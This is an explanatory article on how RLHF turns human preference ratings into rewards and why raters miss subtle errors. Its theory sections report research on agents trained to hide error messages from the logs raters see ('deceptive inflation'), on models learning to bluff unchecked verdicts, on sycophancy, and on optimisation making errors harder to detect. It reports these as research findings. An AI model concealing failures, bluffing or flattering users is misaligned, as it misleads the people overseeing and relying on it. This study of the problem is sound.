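# Which errors human preference feedback catches and which it misses

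## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which output is better. Developers use it when they cannot write a rule for what makes an output good, such as what makes an explanation clear or a reply tactful. Researchers tried it early on in control tasks and later on text, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022.

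Raters may be paid workers, subject experts or ordinary users who vote. A rater who reads two answers quickly will usually spot a repeated paragraph or a rude remark, but finding a false date or an invalid step in an argument takes more work. If raters penalize only the faults that are easy to spot, training may improve how a model writes without correcting its factual and logical errors. Whether that happens depends on each stage between the rater's choice and the finished model.

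### From two answers to a reward

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how a pure predictor and an assistant respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The predictor, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a string of calendar entries. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. Post-training is everything that turns the predictor into the assistant.

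The standard method dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first train a language model on example conversations until it reliably answers requests. They then have it write two answers to the same request, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Developers prefer to collect judgements on answers from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because other models tend to answer differently.

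The rater reads both answers and chooses between them. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, for example five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers usually reduce the grade to a single bit, chosen or rejected, before training on it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes how developers also combine judgements, for instance by majority, when several raters judge the same answers.

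A training run produces far more answers than people could judge, so developers build a stand-in for the rater. This reward model is usually a copy of the assistant with a new final layer that outputs one number, the reward, in place of words. To connect rewards with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between their rewards:

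$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would raise the figure to 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores would not change it.

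Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the raters' choices. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the rater in the example chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the correction widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and a larger correction narrows the gap. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model comes to give high scores to answers with features that raters tend to choose, and low scores to answers with features they tend to reject.

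In the last stage, which needs no rater, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only an estimate of what raters would prefer, and optimising hard for it produces answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore add constraints that keep the language model close to its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same labels of chosen and rejected answers, a method known as direct preference optimisation.

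### What a choice leaves out

The label used to train the reward model records which answer won, but not why. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste as influences on that label, along with the rater's culture and the interface. The reward model can separate these influences only by comparing many choices, and only if each influence affected some rater's choice. An error that no rater noticed affected no choices, so the label is the same as if the statement had been true.

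In a hypothetical example, a user in Denver, a mile above sea level, asks whether the altitude affects cooking pasta. The model answers that water boils there at about 95 °C because the air pressure is lower. It repeats that sentence word for word, then ends by saying that pasta needs less cooking time because the water boils sooner.

The repetition is a conspicuous error, meaning a reader can see it on a quick reading without outside knowledge. Needless refusals, broken formatting and rudeness are also conspicuous errors. The advice about time is a subtle error, which a reader finds only by checking it, knowing the subject or reasoning carefully. Cooler water cooks pasta more slowly, so the pasta needs more time. The mistake is easy to miss because it seems natural that pasta would be done sooner if the water boils sooner.

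Suppose the rater compares this answer with one that gives the same bad advice but doesn't repeat itself. The rater picks the tidier answer, and the reward for repetition falls. The bad advice has no effect because both answers contain it. Now suppose the tidier answer is compared with one that repeats itself but gets the cooking time right. A rater who misses the mistake picks the tidier answer, and the label counts against the correct one. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. An unnoticed error can even help an answer when a confident falsehood reads better than an honest "it depends". Whether training encourages or discourages such errors depends on the balance of these cases.

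Checks on label quality do little about this. One common check, Coyne notes, is to measure how often raters agree. But two raters who both overlook the cooking time agree perfectly. If one rater in three catches the error and votes accordingly, a majority vote discards that rater's finding. Developers can also compare raters' labels with labels of their own, but this helps only if the developers caught the error.

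Whether an error is conspicuous or subtle depends on the rater's expertise, time and tools as well as on the error itself. Someone who has cooked for years in the mountains will see the pasta mistake at once. A rater with ten minutes to spare may reason it out, and one with a search engine may look it up. A programmer can run a piece of code and see a hidden bug crash it. A result about hurried crowd workers may therefore not hold for specialists.

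Who should rate answers depends on what the judgement is for. Coyne argues that raters who supply evidence about facts need to know those facts, while raters who stand for the public's preferences need no special qualification but should be representative. When raters make a single overall choice between two answers, they are expected to both judge the facts and represent the public's preferences.

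### Three separate claims

The complaint that human feedback misses subtle errors combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The claim of low detection is that raters fail to notice many subtle errors. Researchers can test it by giving raters answers with known errors and counting the share they find, called the detection rate. The claim of low weight is that when raters do notice a falsehood, it lowers their overall judgement only slightly, perhaps less than clumsy formatting does. A rater who knows how pasta cooks in Denver might still choose the false answer because it is shorter and better laid out. The claim of survival is that a model trained on such judgements makes subtle errors as often as before, or more often. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after training.

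Training can remove an error that raters rarely notice. If raters catch a mistake one time in ten, those few labels still count against it, and another part of post-training may remove it without any help from raters. Errors can also survive when raters notice every one, because raters who care little about an error will produce a reward model that penalises it little. More time and better tools should help raters notice more errors, but they will not change the choice of a rater who saw the error and preferred the answer anyway.

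### Human ratings in the present mix

When developers first trained language models with RLHF, people were the only reliable source of feedback. By 2025 and 2026, developers were combining human preferences with judgements by other AI models and with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing a model's result on a maths problem with a known answer or running tests on its code. Lambert and colleagues named training with these rewards "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this method wherever a task allows it, but acknowledges that tasks calling for open-ended helpfulness mostly don't.

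With verifiable rewards, catching some subtle errors no longer depends on human attention. A program that compares results will reject a wrong answer however persuasive the text around it, so a model's mathematics can improve even if no rater could follow it. The program usually checks only the result, not the explanation. Advice, summaries and factual prose seldom have a known answer, so their reward has to come from the judgement of a person or a model. A few developers leave such tasks out of reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every request in the reinforcement learning data had a programmatic check, so the developers trained no reward model.

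For the remaining tasks, AI judges now do much of the rating. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs one to ten dollars or more, and one AI preference less than a cent. AI feedback has become the default, though leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent with more bias. That rule fits subtle errors badly, because if most raters overlook the same kind of mistake, human labels are biased too, and buying more of them will not average the bias away.

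An AI judge can work from a rubric, a list of criteria for one request, such as "states that pasta takes longer at altitude". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet and a weighted sum gives the reward. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The language model itself judged answers using rubrics, and the company used only a small set of human annotations.

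Other developers still train their AI judges to predict human choices. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a generative reward model as one that first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores and ranks them. Such a model might well find the pasta mistake. But in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA trained its judge to match recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. The data included human-labelled comparisons and votes from Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous answers. If the human missed an error that should have decided the comparison, the judge loses reward when it catches the error and ranks the answers accordingly.

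Most recipes use several of these methods side by side. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used programs to check logic, code and instruction following, and AI verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable answer, it used a generative reward model trained on preference pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) trained a specialist "alignment teacher" primarily by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, and then trained the final Super model to imitate this and other specialists. The alignment teacher supplied the signal for 20% of the requests in the first round of imitation and 30% in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. These shares describe requests in one phase and do not measure how much human preferences shaped the finished model.

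Developers can also run RLHF without collecting new human ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does this with an existing open reward model, so human judgement enters only through whatever data that model was trained on. The paper warns that the model's scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

Some companies disclose much less about their use of human ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, but gives no quantities. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models.

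## What uneven detection does to the reward in theory

Even if raters disliked all errors equally, training would penalise some far more than others, because raters notice some far more often. A simple model shows how large the difference can get. Take two answers to the same request that differ only in that one contains an error. The rater notices the error with probability d and then picks the clean answer. A rater who misses the error sees no difference and picks at random. The clean answer therefore wins with probability

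$$d + \frac{1-d}{2} = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

The reward model has to reproduce that figure. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other, so the fitted gap is

$$r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{faulty}} = \ln\frac{1+d}{1-d}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that raters notice a repeated sentence 90% of the time and the mistaken advice about pasta 10% of the time. The clean answer then wins 95% of comparisons against the repetitive answer and 55% against the mistaken one, which gives reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.20. Raters notice the repetition nine times as often as the mistake, but the penalty for repetition is almost fifteen times as large.

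Preference labels alone cannot show whether raters missed an error or noticed it but gave it little weight. If every rater noticed the bad advice but let it decide only one comparison in ten, choosing at random in the rest, the clean answer would again win 55% of the time.

### From the reward to the trained model

In the last stage of RLHF, the model seeks high rewards but pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, the probability of each answer y follows a standard formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the basis of their analysis:

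$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability, π is the trained model's, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A smaller β allows the reward to change the model more. For a single error, the formula multiplies the odds that an answer contains it by e^(−Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap.

Suppose each error initially appears in half of the answers and β is 0.5. The repetition falls to about 0.3% of answers, while the bad advice falls only to about 40%. Now suppose the bad advice also earns 0.3 more reward because it sounds better, as it might if raters like an assertive tone. This outweighs the penalty of 0.20, so the bad advice rises from 50% to about 55% of answers. The table also includes a case in which developers loosen the constraint to β = 0.1.

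| Illustrative error | Clean answer wins | Share of answers after training, β = 0.5 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous, noticed 90% of the time | 95% | 0.3% | almost none |
| Subtle, noticed 10% of the time | 55% | 40% | 12% |
| Subtle, and sounds better by 0.3 | 47.5% | 55% | 73% |

Stronger optimisation amplifies even a slight preference among raters, making a subtle error rarer if they disfavour it and more common if they favour it. Developers cannot simply optimise harder to remove such errors, because that also magnifies every other flaw in the reward model.

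The effect also depends on the starting rate. If the model had given the bad advice in only 1% of answers, the tilt in the last row would have raised that to just 1.2% at β = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in a fault's frequency scales with the share of answers that have it multiplied by the share that do not, so the change is small when a model almost always gets a fact right.

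### When the model affects what raters see

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but a model that acts on a computer can change it, because some of its actions determine what the rater sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater is careful and consistent but sees only part of what happened, for example a log file. The rater forms a belief about what the model did and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief, but the learning algorithm treats the judgement as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater.

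In one of their examples, a model has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The model can also redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. Hiding a failure this way loses another r points because the user dislikes it. If r is 5, an honest failure totals −4 points and a hidden one −9.

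After a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers, just as it would if the model had stopped after installing them, which would be worth 1 point. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values this log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9), or −1. An honest failure scores −4, so the hidden failure looks three points better although it is actually five points worse. Hiding error messages doesn't change the log when the installation succeeds, so on balance training favours hiding them. In general, training favours hiding if the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the number of extra points lost when a failure is hidden. Here that threshold is 50%. Lang and colleagues simulated the example, and the model changed its behaviour at the predicted threshold.

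They call this failure deceptive inflation. The model's behaviour looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour does, and the rater overestimates it by more on average. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

More suspicion does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only one time in five, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 60% likely. The best course is to stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point, but the rater would value that short log at −5. Attempting the CUDA installation with full logging earns −1 on average, and the rater values it correctly because nothing is hidden. Training therefore teaches the model to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the rater underestimates the model less but the behaviour is worth less. They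 compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem is that if RLHF picks a behaviour that is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, the result must show at least one of these failures. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the difference grows, which can happen only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. The same reasoning covers direct preference optimisation.

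Developers could try to correct for what raters cannot see by giving the learning algorithm an exact account of the rater's beliefs. When Lang and colleagues did this, the algorithm found the best behaviour in three of four small test cases where standard RLHF did not. But if two outcomes always look the same to the rater, no number of comparisons can separate their values. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the model suppressed error messages.

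The theorem concerns raters who cannot observe everything that happened, but a rater of ordinary text can usually see the whole answer. A claim that the rater lacks the time or knowledge to check may have much the same effect as an unseen event, and Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which training on feedback from hurried raters produced misleading answers. The theorem does not cover such unchecked claims, and it gives the direction of the failure but not its size.

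### Which errors are left

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies similar reasoning to plans to have AI agents carry out alignment research. This is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, and much of it consists of what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to its more capable successor.

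They argue that training on human feedback makes research look correct to human judges, which on these tasks is weak evidence that it is correct. They reason that training removes the mistakes judges recognise, so the remaining mistakes resemble the ones people overlook. Later human review is then poorly suited to finding them, because it relies on the same kind of judgement that missed them before.

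This effect can be strong, as a calculation with the illustrative numbers shows. Suppose each answer starts with an even chance of repetition and, independently, an even chance of bad advice, and that the two penalties add up. A hundred answers then contain 100 errors on average, of which raters would notice 50. After training with β = 0.5, a hundred answers contain about 40 errors, of which raters would notice about four. The errors raters would notice have fallen by more than 90%, while total errors have fallen by about 60%.

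In this example the model has improved, and even unnoticed errors have dropped from 50 to 36. But a review is less valuable, because it now catches about a tenth of the errors instead of half. A larger share of errors can therefore be hard to spot even as the total falls, so evidence of one change is not evidence against the other.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that optimisation could make errors harder to spot over time, provided the model has several ways of making a mistake. For example, if it can give the bad advice in a blunt form that raters catch half the time or in a form they catch one time in ten, training with β = 0.5 makes the blunt form about six times rarer relative to the other, even if nobody rewards concealment as such.

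The paper gives further reasons to expect errors to go undetected. AI agents may make mistakes that human reviewers do not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Agents built from the same model may repeat one another's errors, and reviewers may hurry because the agents produce so much work. Later results expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but a mistake in alignment may come to light only after developers have deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch, so their argument is mainly a forecast about harder work.

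### Random misses and systematic bias

The argument is strongest where raters' judgements are biased and weaker where raters miss errors at random. In the simple model, a rater who misses an error chooses between the answers by coin flip, which favours neither. Any detection rate above zero therefore leaves the answer without the error ahead, so misses shrink the penalty for the error without reversing it.

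Experiments with noisy labels support this up to a point. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected comparisons. The reward models performed as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, although their confidence changed. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the reward followed the same trend as with clean labels. The paper hypothesizes that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear.

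Those findings are less reassuring for very subtle errors. In the simple model, 30–40% wrong labels correspond to detection rates of 40% down to 20%, but an error that raters notice one time in ten gives 45%. The random swaps were also spread over all comparisons, while missed errors are concentrated in those where a subtle fault is the main difference.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works out how many labels low attention costs. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice have two parts:

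$$\text{log-odds} = \text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{true difference in value}$$

The default covers influences such as a familiar format or the order of the answers. When it is zero, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better is inversely proportional to the square of the product of attention and the true difference, so halving attention quadruples the labels. For the subtle error above, Xing's lower bound implies that at least 81 independent votes on a pair are needed to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. For the conspicuous error, the bound is less than one vote. A reward model can pool evidence from many pairs, but only if it recognises the same kind of fault in each, which is probably easier for repetition than for false facts.

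A near-even vote is therefore ambiguous. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. Standard reward models treat both as a small difference in value. Recording how long raters take may help to separate them. When 25 people judged the angle of bars, Xing found that their response times carried information about the size of the difference and their choices carried almost none, though the task did not involve judging text.

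A reversal normally requires a default that favours wrong answers. Shapira and colleagues study this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimisation increases a fault only if faulty answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward gap favours agreement exactly when the raters' average log-odds do. Because the average is over log-odds rather than votes, a few decisive rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. If the wrong answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% in the tenth pair, its average log-odds are negative.

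Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They next had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

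Uneven detection alone can reverse a ranking, an exception to the rule that a reversal needs bias. Xing describes three answers, A, B and C, from best to worst in true quality. B's advantage over C is easy to see, while A's advantage over either is hard to see. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but no single set of scores can match all three figures. The best fit gives A about 0.99, B about 1.11 and C zero. The reward model ranks B first because raters see so clearly that it beats C.

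How much this matters in practice is unclear. In 15,001 votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, Xing found more inconsistency of this kind than chance would explain, but it was small and could also come from pooling different users and requests. A default in favour of wrong answers can cause a reversal more simply. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) models feedback that is biased on a limited set of requests. If a learner can identify those requests, it can concentrate its questions on them and bring its expected loss below a chosen level. Otherwise, it has no indication of which labels may be unreliable.

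### Learning honesty from checkable cases

A model might also learn honesty where checks are reliable and apply it elsewhere. Some evidence supports this. *TruthRL* (2025) trained models on questions with known answers and gave a neutral reward for declining to answer. The models then invented fewer answers on a set of school mathematics problems outside the training domain, without losing accuracy. Those problems also have known answers, so the result shows transfer only between two checkable domains.

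In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examine what happens when only one of the possible answers is checked. A small model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker tests that input. If it answers "correct", it is rewarded without a check. The model is therefore always rewarded for calling a buggy program correct, much as it would be for a false claim that no rater can catch.

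Their rule of thumb is that honesty should survive if pr/b is above 1, where b is the reward for the unchecked verdict, r is the reward for a valid failing input and p is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. One of their code models started with p at 0.735, so equal rewards would favour bluffing. Across logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsing. Slightly below it, some models recovered because practice raised p. When the experimenters instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold. Too large a reward for finding bugs also did harm. At a ratio of 3, two code models called only about half of the correct programs correct.

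Honesty in these experiments depended on the payoffs in the cases the check missed. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after the model had learned to bluff, so the bluffing there was not due to a lack of knowledge.

Whether honesty transfers further depends on how the checked cases relate to the unchecked ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for asking how many measurable requirements a learner must meet before it also meets related ones that nobody tested. Any guarantee depends on assumptions about how the tested and untested requirements are connected. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot directly measure transfer to a task if they cannot judge performance on it. They therefore propose experiments on tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert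 cannot, with the expert's verdict standing in for the truth.

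## Which errors lower a rater's score

The calculations above used invented figures for how often an error affects raters' choices. Researchers can estimate an error's effect from real ratings by collecting overall scores for many answers, recording which errors each answer contains, and working out how much lower the score is when that error is present. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023; ICLR 2024) did this for ten kinds of error.

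Six of the ten error types are usually easy to notice: harmful or offensive content, bad grammar or spelling, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, ignored formatting or length instructions, and straying off topic. A seventh is acting outside a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call. The other three, which usually take more work to find, are factual errors, contradictions within the answer, and inconsistency with the request, as when a summary changes a detail of the article.

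Four language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Together with the reference texts from each dataset, these made 900 answers. One group of crowdworkers, paid raters recruited online, marked which errors on a checklist each answer contained. They were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. A different group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, the checklist could not draw the scorers' attention to errors they would otherwise have overlooked.

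Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the score with the others held constant. Six of the ten errors had an effect. Refusal lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The researchers concluded that overall scores had "fairly good coverage" of the errors but under-represented factual errors and inconsistency.

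### How far to trust the weights

The four errors with no measured effect, which included harmful content and bad grammar, each appeared in less than 1% of answers. The researchers used lasso regression, which sets weak effects to exactly zero. In the usual form of lasso, with the setting they chose, an error found in 1% of answers gets a nonzero weight only if it lowers the score by more than about one point. The zeros therefore don't show that raters tolerate offensive or ungrammatical answers. Lasso also shrinks the weight of a rare error more than that of a common one, but this can't explain why refusals had a larger weight than factual errors, because refusals were rarer.

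A more serious problem is that the factuality marks are less reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors. Wrong marks make an error appear to lower scores less than it does. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error that lowers the score by one point, and crowdworkers mark four answers as faulty. If all four marks are correct, the marked answers score 0.83 points lower than the rest, so missed errors alone make little difference. If two of the four marks are wrong, the gap falls to 0.31. Such mistakes could explain some of the difference between the effects of refusal and factuality on scores.

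The weights also don't show whether scorers missed an error or noticed it, but the scorers' pay suggests that many had no time to check. They earned £0.30 for each pair of answers, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, so that worker spent under a minute and a half reading each request and scoring both answers.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a much larger set of ratings, collected in late 2023, in which 1,396 people chatted with 21 models and scored 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues measured features of each text by computer and compared answers to the same request. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings added 1.93 points. Scores fell by 2.14 points for each standard deviation increase in refusals and disclaimers such as "as an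 AI". An actual refusal lowered the score by more than that, because few answers contain one, so a single refusal is several standard deviations above average. Broken-off text, invented dialogue and heavy repetition also lowered scores.

These people had earlier rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, almost level with helpfulness at the top of the list. But Chen and colleagues did not directly measure factual errors, so they could not tell whether such errors lowered the scores. They found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The association was weak, but it suggests how someone who cares about accuracy might still reward length instead.

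### Answers with deliberate faults

Researchers can avoid unreliable error marks by inserting the errors themselves. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, then checked and edited the results by hand. Some versions contained factual errors, and others the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. Crowdworkers judged 5,280 pairs, and 20 people whom the researchers call experts judged a sample of 200. These experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries but did not specialize in the questions' subjects.

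Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts the result, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a tie counting as half a win. The table converts their ratings into the predicted result for a correct long answer against each faulty version.

| Fault in the other answer | Correct answer wins, crowdworkers | Correct answer wins, experts |
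|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Half the length, no errors | 67% | 68% |

Several major factual errors lowered crowdworkers' ratings about as much as bad grammar did, and less than brevity did. Crowdworkers rated the long answer with major errors at 1025 and the short correct one at 970. The experts reversed that order, rating them 892 and 1029. The experts' figures are rough because versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, but the gap for major errors is too large to be due to the small sample.

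The major errors were fairly easy to spot. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A reader needs no special knowledge to doubt this advice. Crowdworkers also barely lowered their ratings for bad grammar, which is at least as easy to see. Their ratings look more like hurried or inattentive judgement of every fault except brevity than a strong dislike of conspicuous errors. Wu and Aji had tried to prevent careless rating by recruiting only workers with excellent records and making them wait 20 seconds before answering.

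In a follow-up, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. Crowdworkers gave short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy rating as short correct answers (955 and 963). This suggests that they seldom noticed the errors, since the accuracy ratings should have differed more if they had noticed them but given them little weight overall. The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings, which suggests that they noticed the errors and gave them considerable weight.

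Raters seem to give factual errors more weight when they know the subject. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare long answers and explain their choices. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In a sample of 50 explanations, they mentioned factuality 36 times, more than any other quality. Crowdworkers who had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using web documents, mentioned it 20 times in 50 explanations. The crowdworkers were more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail.

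The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different questions. The crowdworkers' explanations were also optional and only about a third as long, so the crowdworkers would probably have mentioned fewer things anyway. In both groups, how easy an answer was to follow decided the choice more often than any other quality. The experts also disagreed among themselves, partly because they valued the same qualities differently.

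People can also notice that an adviser is unreliable without liking it much less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants consulted AI advisers that were either helpful or sometimes misleading. They rated the advisers out of 7 before learning the correct answers. Average reliability ratings were 4.0 for the misleading advisers and 5.4 for the helpful ones, while average likeability ratings were 4.9 and 5.3. Liking is not the same as an overall preference, so this is only indirect evidence that the errors people notice have little effect on their preferences.

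### How first impressions spread

Raters who form a poor opinion of an answer may then find faults in it that are not there. Hosking and colleagues saw this in an attention check, where they sometimes showed raters an answer the model had written to a different request. A correct recipe for gin, for example, is irrelevant to someone who asked about pasta, but it is still correct. Raters gave the mismatched answer the lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so most were reading with some care.

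Crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched answers as less relevant and less consistent with the request. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not change. Their overall impression of an answer seems to have affected the judgements that take effort but not those they can make at a glance.

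Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an opinion early and let it influence their marks on individual criteria. Some raters may instead have regarded a gin recipe as a false answer to a question about pasta, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. In either case, the factuality marks partly measure how good the whole answer seemed. This would make factual errors look more closely tied to the overall score than they are, whereas random mistakes in the marks make them look less closely tied. The published results don't show which effect was larger.

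The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave each answer an overall score after completing the checklist. Almost every error correlated more strongly with their scores than with those of the separate group. Hosking and colleagues take this as a sign that the checklist made raters give the listed errors more weight. But the same person supplied both the marks and the score, so any mistaken impression would have affected both and strengthened the correlation even if the checklist had not changed how raters weighed errors.

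### Confident and hesitant answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Other versions used simple or complex language, and a baseline had no added instruction. This produced 1,500 new answers from the same four models and Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The authors checked 300 of these answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as faulty.

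| Tone of the answer | Factual errors: crowd / authors | Inconsistency: crowd / authors | Repetition: crowd / authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| No instruction | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 5.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 1.2 / 10.5 |

As the tone of answers became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors while the authors found more. Crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers, but at about a tenth of it in assertive ones. These ratios are not detection rates, because crowdworkers may have marked some answers that had no error. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims and may explain why the authors found fewer.

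Repetition is a conspicuous error, yet crowdworkers seem to have missed most of it in assertive answers. They also marked it in only 3.2% of the answers in complex language, while the authors found it in 15.2%. How easily raters notice an error may therefore depend partly on the answer's style.

The authors had predicted that confidence would hide errors, and they acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the five versions, each rate rests on about 60 answers, a dozen or so of them faulty, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The crowd's failure to find most of the errors is a much larger effect.

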